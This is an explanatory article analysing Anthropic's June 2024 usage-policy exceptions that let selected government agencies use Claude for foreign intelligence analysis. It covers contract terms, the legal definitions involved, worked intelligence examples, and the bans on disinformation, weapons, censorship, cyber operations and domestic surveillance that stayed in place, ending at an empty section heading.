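# Anthropic's June 2024 usage-policy exceptions for government agencies

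## What Anthropic announced in June 2024

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, and publishes rules on how customers may use them. In June 2024, it announced in "Expanding access to Claude for government" that it had written contractual exceptions to those rules for "carefully selected" government agencies. The exceptions let these agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, which ordinarily means studying information already collected about foreign governments, organizations and persons. Anthropic said all other restrictions remained, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

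The exceptions take up one paragraph of a short announcement that is mostly about topics such as citizen services, cloud hosting and Anthropic's work with government testing institutes. Anthropic introduced them as an example of how it was adapting its service agreements to governments' needs. The effect of such an exception depends on the original rule and how it bound customers.

### How a usage policy binds a customer

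A usage policy lists the things a supplier forbids its customers to do with a product, including some that are legal. Software and cloud companies have long published such lists, usually under the name "acceptable use policy". Anthropic also used that name until 2024, when it shortened the name to "Usage Policy".

The policy is legally binding because it is part of the customer's contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), effective 1 May 2024, incorporated the policy by reference and allowed customers to use Claude only in compliance with it. Customers also had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users complied, and had to cooperate when Anthropic requested information about how they were using the service. If a third party brought a claim over a use that broke the policy, the customer had to defend Anthropic and cover the damages.

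Anthropic could make general updates to the policy on its own, but any other amendment had to be in writing and signed by both parties. A customer that wanted an exception to a particular ban therefore needed a signed document, which is presumably why Anthropic called the exceptions "contractual".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) made the company's Trust and Safety Team responsible for monitoring use of the models, and allowed the company to throttle (slow or cap requests), suspend or terminate the access of anyone who broke the rules. Under the commercial terms, Anthropic could suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believed that a violation of its policy was under way, without waiting for an arbitrator to review the case. It then had to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and to restore access once the customer had fixed the problem. To end the contract for a material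 breach, Anthropic had to give 30 days' notice, during which the customer could cure the breach.

Federal buyers get an adapted set of terms. Carahsoft, a reseller, offers federal agencies a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* whose attachments include the June 2024 Usage Policy. The policy binds the agency much as it binds a company, but several of the surrounding provisions differ:

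- Federal law governs the contract in place of California law.
- The duty to defend Anthropic against third-party claims falls away for agencies that the law forbids to take on such open-ended debts.
- An update to the Usage Policy generally waits until the agency's current order has run out, unless the agency buys more services in the meantime.
- Anthropic must go on performing while a formal claim is pending, although it may still suspend or terminate for breach, on notice, so far as the law permits.

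These terms date from 2025 and do not contain the exceptions. They show the baseline, which is that an agency that buys Claude without a special agreement accepts the general policy with all its bans.

### The policy of 6 June 2024

The version in force at the time of the announcement took effect on 6 June 2024. Anthropic divided it into three parts.

The Universal Usage Standards list the banned uses and apply to every user. They have twelve headings, including children's safety, critical infrastructure, weapons, misinformation, elections, fraud and sexually explicit content. The heading most relevant to an intelligence agency covers criminal justice, law enforcement, censorship and surveillance. It bars users from targeting or tracking a person's physical location, emotional state or communications without that person's consent, and Anthropic gave facial recognition, battlefield management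 and predictive policing as examples.

The High-Risk Use Case Requirements allow use under certain conditions in seven areas: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and the automatic production of journalism. A qualified professional must review any advice or decision that directly affects an individual before it goes out, and the customer must disclose that it used Anthropic's services. Under the Disclosure Requirements, which are narrower still, anyone who runs a customer-facing chatbot, or a product that lets minors interact directly with the model, must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system.

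The four bans that Anthropic singled out in its announcement all belong to the universal standards. But Anthropic kept "all other restrictions", so the conditions in the remaining parts presumably still applied to the selected agencies. For example, an agency that used Claude to help decide who qualified for housing would still have needed the professional review.

The universal standards already contained one exception for public bodies. Anthropic banned any official law enforcement application but allowed police organizations to use Claude for back-office work, such as internal training and document summarization, and for analyzing data to find missing persons, provided that this did not impair anyone's civil liberties or human rights. Anyone can read that exception and check whether a given use complies with it. With the government exceptions, Anthropic instead leaves the public ban unchanged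 and lifts it for one customer through a private contract.

### The order of events

The usage policy effective on 6 June allowed such contracts through its tailoring clause, a sentence just before the universal standards. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to agree on different use restrictions with certain government customers where it judged the safeguards adequate.

The announcement came about three weeks later. *Claude goes to War?* (2024), a post on a British investors' forum timestamped 19:12 on 26 June 2024, quotes the paragraph on the exceptions in full. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company through which Anthropic was offering the models, called the announcement "today's news" in AWS News' *Highlights from the 2024 AWS Summit Washington, DC keynote* (2024), also dated 26 June.

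Anthropic first gave itself a general power and then announced one use of it. The wording suggests that it had government contracts in mind when it drafted the clause, which refers to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The announcement similarly refers to the "missions, and legal authorities" of governments. The date Anthropic signed the first of these contracts is not public, and it could have been before 6 June.

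Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September 2023, had no such clause and made no provision for separate terms with governments. It banned weapons design, disinformation campaigns, covert tracking and battlefield management, and it included a shorter form of the allowance for police back offices, which then covered only US organizations. A business unsure about its plans could ask Anthropic by email. The stated penalties were milder. Anthropic might issue a warning, adjust the product's safety settings or suspend access, but the policy did not mention termination. Anthropic may have issued another version between this one and that of June 2024, so the clause could have been added at any point in those nine months.

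Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, a summary of key changes for customers, listed the restructured text, the new high-risk categories and the new disclosure duties, but left out the governmental clause. The omission may mean little, since the summary has only three points on the policy and few of its readers were governments. Anthropic could already make exceptions without the clause, because two signatures were enough to amend its standard commercial terms. The clause added public notice that some government customers might have different rules from those on the website.

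### The offer through AWS

Anthropic announced the exceptions alongside a product launch. It made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalogue from which American intelligence agencies buy software, and in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government work with strict security requirements. Haiku was the smallest and fastest of the three Claude 3 models Anthropic had released in March 2024, and Sonnet was the middle one. The offer did not include Opus, the largest, or the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic also mentioned in the announcement that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with its American counterpart.

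It is unclear whether the GovCloud half of the offer was fully in place by June. In *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024), a notice dated 31 October, AWS told customers of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models, that they could use Claude 3 Haiku in the western GovCloud region "beginning today". The June offer may have been through the Marketplace and the October one through Bedrock, or the announcement may have come before the service was available. The discrepancy does not affect the exceptions, but it is a reason not to treat the June announcement as proof that agencies were already using the models.

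Most of the uses Anthropic described were civilian. Agencies could improve services to citizens, review and prepare documents faster, inform policy with data and build realistic training scenarios. For the near future, Anthropic mentioned disaster response, public health and energy grid management. Few of these uses would have needed an exception, because the general policy does not forbid government work such as summarizing files. Intelligence analysis was the only listed use that required Anthropic to change its terms.

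Customers who buy Claude through AWS are still bound by Anthropic's Usage Policy. AWS's page *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller, and the August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms there incorporates the policy, as its direct terms do. But buying through AWS can affect how Anthropic enforces the policy. In an earlier version of the Bedrock terms, Anthropic explained that AWS gave it usage data, such as the volume of use or the submission of harmful content, but not customers' prompts or the model's answers. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could learn of a problem without being able to read what the customer had asked. Whether the arrangement applied to the intelligence agencies is not public, though it would be surprising if Anthropic could see more of their work than of an ordinary company's.

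### The limit to ASL-2 models

Anthropic added that "at present" the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unlike the Usage Policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a set of commitments about Anthropic's own conduct. It requires the company to take stricter security and safety measures before training or releasing models with more dangerous capabilities. The levels are loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 is for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as some ability to give instructions for making a biological weapon, but whose help is too unreliable, or too similar to what a search engine would find, to be of much practical use. ASL-3 is for models that substantially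 raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy.

In June 2024 every Claude model on sale was at ASL-2, so the limit excluded no model that an agency could have bought. It left open what would happen with stronger models, which began to matter in practice in 2025, when Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 protections. The limit is also poorly suited to intelligence work, because the levels measure how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe, while the obvious worries about such work, such as a false warning of an attack or the monitoring of the wrong people, can arise even with a fairly weak model.

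### Three public texts and the contracts behind them

Outsiders know the government exceptions from three Anthropic texts, which differ in purpose and weight. In the June 2024 announcement, Anthropic explained what it had done and why it thought this beneficial. It also promised to evaluate its government partnerships regularly, but no agency's rights depend on the announcement. The tailoring clause is part of the Usage Policy, and so of any contract that incorporates the policy. It reserves a general power to tailor restrictions, and mentions neither intelligence analysis nor any ban that must stay in place. The clause remains word for word in the current *Usage Policy*.

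The remaining text is "Exceptions to our Usage Policy", a help article in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection of support pages, written to explain what the clause has meant in practice. Anthropic wrote there that it "may allow" selected government entities to carry out foreign intelligence analysis. It also restated the remaining bans, adding domestic surveillance to the four in the announcement. Anthropic can easily revise a support page, so the article is better evidence of its position at the time of reading than of what it agreed with an agency in 2024.

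The contracts are not public, and Anthropic's announcement did not include the names or number of the agencies that signed them. Where a contract and a public text differ, the contract binds the agency. In the federal terms that Carahsoft uses, Anthropic acknowledged that the Freedom of Information Act may require an agency to release material the company considers confidential, after written notice to Anthropic where the law allows it. The Act provides only limited access to agreements with intelligence agencies because it exempts classified information.

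## The permitted use: legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis

The contracts are private, so the best public evidence of what the government exceptions allowed is Anthropic's own phrase, "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic did not define these words, but they have fairly settled meanings in American law and intelligence practice. Those meanings are the natural ones to apply because Anthropic was offering its models to the US Intelligence Community.

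### Foreign intelligence

Congress added the main legal definition of foreign intelligence to the National Security Act in 1992. The United States Code section *Definitions* (2023) defines it as "information relating to the capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations or persons. Congress added international terrorist activities to the definition in 2001. The current version of *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which contains the President's basic rules for the intelligence agencies, uses almost the same wording.

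This definition is very broad because it depends only on whom or what the information concerns. The information need not be secret, and the foreigner need not be a spy, a soldier or a threat to anyone. A press report on a Brazilian firm's wheat exports qualifies, and so does an intercepted order to a missile brigade. The definition can also cover information about Americans, because a phone call between a foreign minister and an American banker is partly about the minister's activities.

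Congress used a narrower term, "foreign intelligence information", in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on electronic surveillance. *50 USC 1801* defines it as information that relates to protecting the country against attack and similar threats, or to its defense and foreign affairs. Information about a "United States person", which includes citizens, permanent residents and most American companies, must be necessary for those purposes, not just related to them. Anthropic did not say which sense it meant. The broad one fits better because it applies to intelligence work in general, while the FISA term mainly limits one way of collecting information.

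American law also separates foreign intelligence from counterintelligence, which protects against foreign spying, sabotage and assassination. Anthropic nevertheless gave sabotage campaigns as an example of foreign intelligence analysis. The example may fit both definitions, because information about a foreign government's sabotage plans is also information about its activities. But Anthropic was probably using "foreign intelligence" loosely, to mean any intelligence about foreigners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named both in a February 2026 statement supporting the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

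The statutory list of intelligence agencies ranges from the CIA and the National Security Agency to small offices in the State and Treasury Departments. It also includes the intelligence arms of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which are mainly law enforcement agencies. An exception for foreign intelligence analysis at the FBI would presumably not have covered the Bureau's ordinary criminal cases, which would have stayed under the general policy's ban on law enforcement applications.

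### Analysis in the intelligence cycle

Intelligence officers usually describe their work as a cycle, which the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides into five steps. Officers first plan what they need to find out (planning and direction). They then gather information, either secretly or from open sources such as foreign newspapers (collection). They put the raw material into a usable form, for example by translating it (processing), then work out what it means and write up their conclusions (analysis and production). Finally, they deliver the result to the officials who need it (dissemination), and those officials may act on it.

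Analysis comes after intelligence collection, such as tapping a phone or photographing an airfield, and before any decision about how to act on the intelligence. Executive Order 12333 has a separate category, covert action, for attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The National Security Council must consider each covert action proposal and send the President a recommendation. An agency would be doing analysis if it used Claude to study a foreign political party's finances, but covert action if it used Claude to write anonymous pamphlets against the party.

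Anthropic gave a similarly narrow account in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed that March against the Pentagon and other agencies. The company said that a government-specific addendum to the Usage Policy let Claude analyze "lawfully collected foreign intelligence information". The complaint describes the contracts in force in 2026, which may differ from those of 2024, but the natural reading in both cases is that the agency already has the information.

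The boundaries are less clear in practice. Translation belongs to processing, so on a strict reading it falls outside analysis, although it would be odd to let a model interpret a message but not translate it. Planning is harder to place because analysts routinely find gaps in what they know and ask for more collection. A model that reads a set of reports and lists the questions they leave open is still doing analysis, but if it then proposes whose phone the agency should tap next, it is helping to direct collection, which Anthropic's phrase does not clearly cover.

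### What makes the analysis legally authorized

An agency's authority to analyze intelligence comes from several sources. Congress creates agencies and gives them missions through statutes such as the National Security Act. The President directs the agencies in Executive Order 12333 to "analyze, produce, and disseminate intelligence" and divides the work among them. FISA governs electronic surveillance inside the United States. Executive Order 12333 also allows agencies to contract with private companies, which covers buying a tool like Claude. They need not reveal who is behind a contract made for authorized intelligence purposes, which may be one reason the agencies that signed with Anthropic remain unnamed.

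Executive branch officials usually decide whether an activity is within these authorities. Under Executive Order 12333, an agency may collect, keep or share information about United States persons only under procedures that its head establishes and the Attorney General approves. To use a technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, either inside the United States or against an American abroad, an agency needs the Attorney General to find probable cause in each case that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Congress and the courts provide some outside checks. Agencies must make new procedures available to the congressional intelligence committees, and a special court rules on much of the electronic surveillance that FISA governs.

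These protections mainly cover Americans and people in the United States. American law allows both targeted and mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries, according to *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the legal limits of government AI use. The post adds that courts have mostly refused to hear cases testing the President's claim to an inherent power to authorize foreign intelligence surveillance. The words "legally authorized" therefore exclude much less when the subject is a foreigner abroad than when it is an American.

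Anthropic has no formal part in these decisions. It wrote in its complaint that the Usage Policy gave it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations. The company had a reason to play down its influence in that lawsuit, since the Pentagon had just labeled it a supply-chain risk, but nothing in the public terms contradicts the statement. Under the condition, the agency in effect promises to stay within its legal authority. Breaking that promise would violate its contract as well as the law, though Anthropic might never find out.

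Another difference is that the 2024 wording required legal authority for the analysis, while the 2026 description requires that the collection was lawful. Suppose an agency has a general power to analyze foreign communications but obtained some of them through an illegal wiretap. Under the 2024 wording, its lawyers could at least argue that the analysis was authorized, but the 2026 wording would exclude those communications.

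The meaning of either condition can also change with the law. President George W. Bush amended the executive order three times between 2003 and 2008, and a later president could widen the agencies' authorities by amending it again. Unless a contract ties the permitted use to the law in force when it was signed, such a change would widen that use without a new agreement with Anthropic.

### The clauses that stood in the way

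Much intelligence analysis never needed an exception. An analyst could already ask Claude to summarize foreign newspapers or explain a country's budget, as any customer may. The general policy becomes an obstacle when the material is private, or when the work is about particular people who have not agreed to it.

Legal authority is enough to satisfy some of the policy's clauses. For example, the June 2024 policy banned violations of "privacy rights as defined by applicable privacy laws", so an agency that acts within those laws complies. Other clauses require permission or consent, or ban an activity outright, and legal authority does not satisfy them. Intercepting a foreign ministry's cables may be lawful under American law, but the ministry has not given permission for others to read them. The following clauses would have prohibited ordinary intelligence tasks.

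| What the June 2024 policy banned | An intelligence task it would catch |
|---|---|
| Misusing, collecting or gaining access to private or confidential information without permission | Drawing on an intercepted diplomatic cable |
| Tracking a person's location or communications without consent | Following a general's movements through phone records |
| Scoring individuals on their trustworthiness | Rating how reliable an informant is |
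| Building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions | Judging from video whether a leader is under stress |
| Official law enforcement applications, apart from a short list | Helping the FBI build a case against a smuggling ring |

Anthropic may have had government "social credit" schemes in mind when it banned trustworthiness scores. But agencies have to judge their informants, and Executive Order 12333 expressly allows them to collect information on the "suitability or credibility" of potential sources. The example in the last row would still be a problem under the exception, because building a criminal case is not foreign intelligence analysis.

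Under the older usage policy, it was open to dispute whether analysis alone broke the privacy and tracking rules. An analyst studying intercepts that a colleague collected last month has not collected anything and is arguably not tracking anyone. An agency's lawyers would therefore have wanted written permission before letting analysts put intercepts into Claude. At least by 2026, Anthropic read the rules more strictly, stating in the complaint that its general policy would not permit civilian users to analyze such information. In the current version, Anthropic explicitly bans tracking people without consent "through analysis of previously collected data" as well as in real time.

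Outsiders cannot tell exactly which clauses the contracts lifted, because Anthropic described the exception's purpose but did not list those clauses. Its statement that "all other restrictions" remained cannot mean that the privacy and tracking clauses applied in full, since the exception would then have allowed very little. Most plausibly, the contracts lifted those clauses only for foreign intelligence analysis. Under that reading, an agency with the exception could have used Claude to study a foreign officer's messages, but not to read its own employees' private messages without their consent.

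### Trafficking and covert campaigns

Anthropic gave three examples of the permitted use in its announcement. It did not describe how an agency would carry them out, but the tasks involved are fairly easy to infer from what language models can do.

An analyst working on "combating human trafficking" might have several thousand intercepted messages, job advertisements and travel records in different languages. The analyst could ask the model to extract every name, phone number and place, flag aliases that seem to belong to the same person, and explain code words. The analyst might then ask for a summary of who in the network recruits the victims, moves them and receives the money. The analyst would check the links against the original records, because a wrong match could make an innocent person appear to be part of the network.

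The general policy already allowed police to search for missing persons, including in trafficking cases. The exception also covered agencies such as the CIA, which are not law enforcement organizations. It allowed an agency to map a foreign network before anyone had reported a victim missing, which is hard to describe as a search for a missing person. It also addressed the use of private data, whereas the police allowance lifted the ban on law enforcement uses but did not obviously lift the separate ban on using private information without permission.

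The police allowance was stricter in one respect, because it included a condition about civil liberties and human rights. The announcement required only that intelligence analysis be legally authorized, which can be a weaker safeguard where the law gives foreigners few rights. The contracts may contain a condition like the one for police that Anthropic did not mention.

Trafficking is also a crime, so useful findings will often go to the police. Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to give law enforcement any help that the law does not preclude. An intelligence analyst could therefore pass on a report that Claude had helped to write. If detectives then used Claude themselves to prepare arrests, that would be law enforcement use, which the exception would not cover. A trafficking ring with no foreign members or connections would not be a subject for foreign intelligence.

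Anthropic's second example, "identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns", mostly means looking for hidden coordination. In a covert influence campaign, a government spreads messages while concealing that it is the source. An analyst might ask the model to search a large batch of social media posts and group those that share unusual phrases, repeat the same translation mistakes or appeared within minutes of each other. The model could also compare the groups with the themes of a government's official media. These similarities are only clues to who is responsible, because real supporters also copy one another's words. An analyst would want other evidence, such as payment records or intercepted instructions, before attributing the campaign to a government.

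To tell a sabotage campaign from a run of accidents, an analyst might give a model repair logs, ship movements and witness reports from a series of damaged undersea cables. The analyst could ask whether the same vessels had been nearby each time and whether bad weather or fishing would explain the damage equally well. A model that finds patterns too readily could do real harm, since the result may be an accusation against another state.

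Foreign influence campaigns often target a domestic audience, so a collection of suspicious posts will include some from Americans who agree with the message. Studying the foreign operators could therefore turn into studying those Americans, which would be subject to the Attorney General's procedures and, under the help article, Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance. The exception covered only identifying the campaign. Writing a deceptive counter-campaign or selecting posts for the government to censor would have violated the bans Anthropic kept.

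### Warning of military activity

The third example was "providing warning in advance of potential military activities". Intelligence agencies call this indications and warning, and it is based on the idea that an army can hide its plans more easily than its preparations. Before an attack, an army usually has to move fuel and ammunition, cancel leave, set up field hospitals and change how its units communicate.

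Analysts begin in peacetime by listing indicators, the steps that a particular adversary would probably take before attacking. They also record what is normal, such as how many trains serve a garrison in an ordinary month. As reports come in, they check which indicators have appeared, how reliable each report is, and whether something innocent, such as an annual exercise, would explain them. They issue a warning when the indicators together make an attack likely enough.

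A calculation with invented numbers shows how analysts can combine warning signs. Suppose they start with a 5 percent probability that a neighboring army is preparing to attack and a 95 percent probability that it is only on exercise. They then learn that it has moved blood supplies to the front, which they believe an army does 60 percent of the time when preparing to attack and 10 percent of the time when on exercise. The sign is six times as likely before an attack, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of about 24 percent. A second, independent sign that is four times as likely before an attack would raise the probability to about 56 percent.

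An analyst who counts signs separately when they are not independent will be far too confident. An exercise in treating casualties, for example, would bring forward both blood supplies and ambulances, so seeing the ambulances after the blood supplies would add little new evidence. Two reports may also come from the same informant.

A language model could help by sorting hundreds of reports under the right indicators, putting them in date order and flagging when two of them probably share a source. It could also list the expected signs that have not appeared, which people tend to overlook. But Anthropic acknowledged in its complaint that models can confidently provide incorrect information and may answer the same prompt differently each time. In the example above, a single invented report about blood supplies would have raised the estimate from 5 to 24 percent. Analysts would therefore need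 to trace each important claim back to the original report.

Anthropic allowed this use on the grounds that warning of military activity opens "a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter" it. A government that learns of an attack weeks ahead can threaten sanctions, offer talks, bring in allies or reveal the plan publicly. In November 2021 the US government sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn Russia against invading Ukraine. Russia invaded the following February, but the advance warning had given Ukraine's partners time to agree on sanctions and prepare military aid.

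The same information can also help a government strike first, and a false alarm could lead it to mobilize and frighten the other side into doing the same. Diplomacy is a good reason to allow the analysis, but the announced exception does not require the warning to be used for diplomacy. Anthropic could hardly have required this, since the analysts who write a warning do not control what ministers and generals do with it.

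### A troop build-up, step by step

The limits of the 2024 wording are easiest to see by keeping the material the same and changing the task. Suppose an analyst at a selected agency gives Claude 40 translated reports and written summaries of satellite images. The documents describe a foreign army gathering near a border, and some of the reports come from intercepted calls.

The analyst first asks for a summary of what has changed in the past two weeks. The exception clearly covers this because the information is about a foreign government's activities, the agency already has it, and the model is only organizing it. Without the exception, the intercepted calls would have been a problem under the general policy.

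Judging whether the army intends to attack is harder and leaves more room for error, but it is still analysis. The statutory definition of foreign intelligence includes the word "intentions", and Anthropic's third example, advance warning of potential military activities, would make little sense if the model could count tanks but not consider how they might be used.

The analyst then asks what the government should do, and the wording is unclear on this point. Some versions of the question are still about the foreign government. For instance, estimating how its leaders would react to sanctions means studying their intentions. But choosing between sanctions and a naval deployment is a decision about American policy.

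American intelligence agencies draw a similar line for their analysts. They have had common analytic standards since 2007, most recently re-approved in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the US government's intelligence website. *ICD 203*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive that contains the standards, requires that assessments not be shaped to advocate a policy viewpoint. If Anthropic used "analysis" in the profession's sense, the exception did not cover policy recommendations. Anthropic seems to have thought so too, since Axios reported in *Scoop* (2025) that by October 2025 the company was planning to allow recommendations as well as analysis.

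Even so, a task outside the exception was not necessarily banned. The general policy did not forbid foreign policy advice, so any customer could give Claude newspaper reports of the same build-up and ask what the government should do. The exception allowed the agency to use the private intercepted calls for analysis, but it is unclear whether the agency could also use them for advice.

Finally, the analyst asks the model to rank the army's depots and command posts as sites to strike. The 2024 wording does not cover this, because planning an attack falls under the ban on the use of weapons, which remained in force. The general policy also forbade helping with "any act of violence" against people or property, and its ban on tracking covered battlefield management.

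However, the analyst could instead ask which depots the army depends on most. That is a normal question in a study of military capabilities, and the answer might help show how soon an attack could begin. The answer might also be the same list of depots in the same order. Whether the agency had stayed within the exception would then depend on how it used the list, which Anthropic probably could not see.

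## The bans that stayed: disinformation, weapons, censorship, cyber operations and domestic surveillance

The bans Anthropic kept affected what an agency could do with Claude as much as the exception did. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* lists four, on disinformation, weapons, censorship and cyber operations, and the help article adds domestic surveillance.

These are short labels that only loosely match the rules in the general Usage Policy. The phrases "malicious cyber operations" and "domestic surveillance" do not appear in the June 2024 policy, so readers have to find the clauses each label refers to in order to learn what the remaining ban meant.

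| Kept ban | Headings that covered it in June 2024 | Headings that have covered it since 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | Misinformation; political campaigns and elections | Disinformation; deceptive campaigns; democratic processes |
| Design or use of weapons | Weapons and regulated goods; violence; surveillance | Weapons; violence; surveillance |
| Censorship | Law enforcement, censorship and surveillance | Surveillance, censorship and law enforcement |
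| Malicious cyber operations | Privacy and identity; critical infrastructure | Computer and network systems; critical infrastructure |
| Domestic surveillance | Law enforcement, censorship and surveillance | Surveillance, censorship and law enforcement |

Anthropic revised these clauses in September 2025 and again in November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, but some go further for government customers because they remove wording that an agency's lawyers could have relied on. An agency with an older contract may still be under the older wording.

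### Disinformation

In June 2024 Anthropic barred users from creating and spreading deceptive information about "a group, entity or person", from advancing conspiracy theories aimed at a target, and from providing false medical or scientific information. It also barred them from impersonating real organizations or inventing personas to mislead people about where content came from. Under the heading on elections, it also banned campaigns that use false information to discredit people or institutions.

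An agency may use Claude to analyze a foreign influence network and find the accounts behind it. But if the agency then has Claude write replies in the names of fifty invented citizens, it breaks the clause on personas, even if every reply is true.

The US military ran such a campaign during the pandemic, using fake social media accounts to turn people in the Philippines against a Chinese vaccine. Participants in *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation*, an early 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, cited that operation as a reason to worry about what military customers might do with Claude. Using Claude to write the campaign's posts would have violated the 2024 policy's clauses on personas and false medical information.

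However, the clause on personas applied only to people who misattributed content "without consent or legal right". If the President approved a covert action in which officers posed as local journalists, the agency's lawyers could argue that the approval gave the officers a legal right to the disguise. Anthropic was probably thinking of matters such as ghostwriting and licensed characters, and it named disinformation campaigns among the bans it kept, which counts against the lawyers' reading. The qualification was still in the September 2025 wording quoted in the LessWrong discussion, but it is gone from the current policy, which exempts only clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

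Secret funding of honest work is a harder case. Suppose an agency secretly pays for a foreign newspaper whose reporters write accurate stories about their government's corruption under their own names. The CIA supported Radio Free Europe in roughly this way until the early 1970s. If the agency in this example used Claude to edit and translate the articles, the 2024 clauses on misinformation would hardly apply, because the articles are accurate and nobody is posing as someone else. The closest rule, a ban on promoting political positions, appeared under the heading on elections and fit corruption reporting poorly.

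The current policy bars users from hiding who sponsors messages "intended to influence public opinion" and from spreading content through outlets that only appear to be independent. It also bars them from building tools for such a campaign, or planting misleading websites so that search engines and AI systems will repeat their claims.

When Anthropic announced the new section, it said that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It said its policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. That is a fair description of the rules on fake accounts. It is less convincing for real newspapers with hidden sponsors, because it is hard to find a rule in the 2024 text that covers them.

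A smaller change may prohibit some defensive work. In 2024 most of the misinformation clauses applied to users who "create and disseminate" false material, and later versions use "create or disseminate". An analyst might ask Claude for a thousand imitation propaganda posts to train a program that detects real ones. The older wording did not prohibit this, because nobody outside the agency would see the posts. Read literally, the newer wording does, although Anthropic would have little reason to object.

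Anthropic relaxed its rules on open persuasion in the September 2025 version of its usage policy. The 2024 policy barred users from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position", and from lobbying officials. On its face, this stopped an embassy from using Claude to draft a signed article urging its host country to join a sanctions regime. In *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the new version, the company explained that the blanket ban had also limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. It narrowed the ban to uses that were deceptive, disruptive or targeted at voters. An embassy can now use Claude to make its case, as long as it does so under its own name.

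### Weapons

Anthropic announced that its restriction on "the design or use of weapons" would remain. But the weapons clause in its June 2024 policy listed only producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and "other systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". It did not list using them. For example, helping an air force decide when to fire missiles it already owns is not one of the five listed activities.

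The ban on use therefore had to come from elsewhere in the policy, most likely from the clause on acts of violence, which made no exception for lawful force. Under the heading on critical infrastructure, the policy also barred interfering with military bases and destroying power grids. This clause was not limited to any one country's bases or power grids, so its wording would cover an American strike on a foreign airfield, though Anthropic may have had terrorists and foreign saboteurs in mind.

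Anthropic's policy also listed "battlefield management applications", along with facial recognition and predictive policing, as examples of tracking a person without consent. It had no separate clause for them. A battlefield management system gathers the positions of friendly and enemy forces, displays them on a shared map and helps commanders decide which unit should move or fire.

On any reading, the ban covers software that tracks enemy officers by their phones. A system that plots only the positions of warships is a less clear case because it tracks machines. The ban would cover it if Anthropic meant to include all battlefield management, but not if battlefield management was only an example of the rule about persons. The other examples favor the broader reading, since much predictive policing forecasts which streets will see crime rather than tracking particular people.

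Most weapons design cases are easier to decide. An agency could not use Claude to improve a warhead, but it could use it to estimate a foreign missile's range from intercepted test data, because that range is part of a foreign government's capabilities.

Work on defenses is harder to classify. Suppose engineers recover a foreign drone and ask Claude to explain its guidance system. That is analysis, even though the explanation would also help someone build a copy. They then ask for help designing a small missile to shoot down such drones. The missile is a weapon in the ordinary sense, but its target has no crew. Whether the 2024 clause covered it depends on whether its words about human life applied to every item on the list or only to the "other systems" at the end. The current clause refers to "lethal or destructive force", which covers the missile.

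Anthropic reached that wording in two steps. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause from September 2025. Anthropic had removed marketing and distributing from the banned activities, so a manufacturer could apparently use Claude to write a brochure for a weapon it sold legally. It had added illegal acquisition, the design of "weaponization and delivery processes", and specific bans on high-yield explosives and on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The news report *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* pointed out that the company did not highlight these changes in its own summary. The clause still did not mention the use of an ordinary weapon.

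The November 2026 version of Anthropic's usage policy bars users from developing or operating software for the operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Targeting means choosing what to attack, fire control means aiming and timing the shot, and engagement is the attack itself. Users also may not mount weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles. According to *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic said it had found several attempts to use Claude to develop weapons guidance or control software.

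An officer who asks Claude to match aircraft to targets would now break the weapons clause directly. In 2024 Anthropic would have had to rely on the clause about violence, which is so broad that it needs some unstated limit. A model that schedules trucks carrying shells to an artillery battery facilitates violence in a sense, but so does one that helps run the army's payroll. The policy has never made clear where such support ends and the use of weapons begins.

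In its March 2026 complaint against the Pentagon, Anthropic stated that the Usage Policy had "always prohibited" lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The June 2024 text does not specifically mention autonomous weapons. It covers them only through general bans on violence, which apply equally to a strike that a human officer has approved. The complaint therefore describes a much narrower ban than the policy does, which is understandable in a dispute with a military customer whose operations Anthropic had by then agreed to support.

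### Censorship

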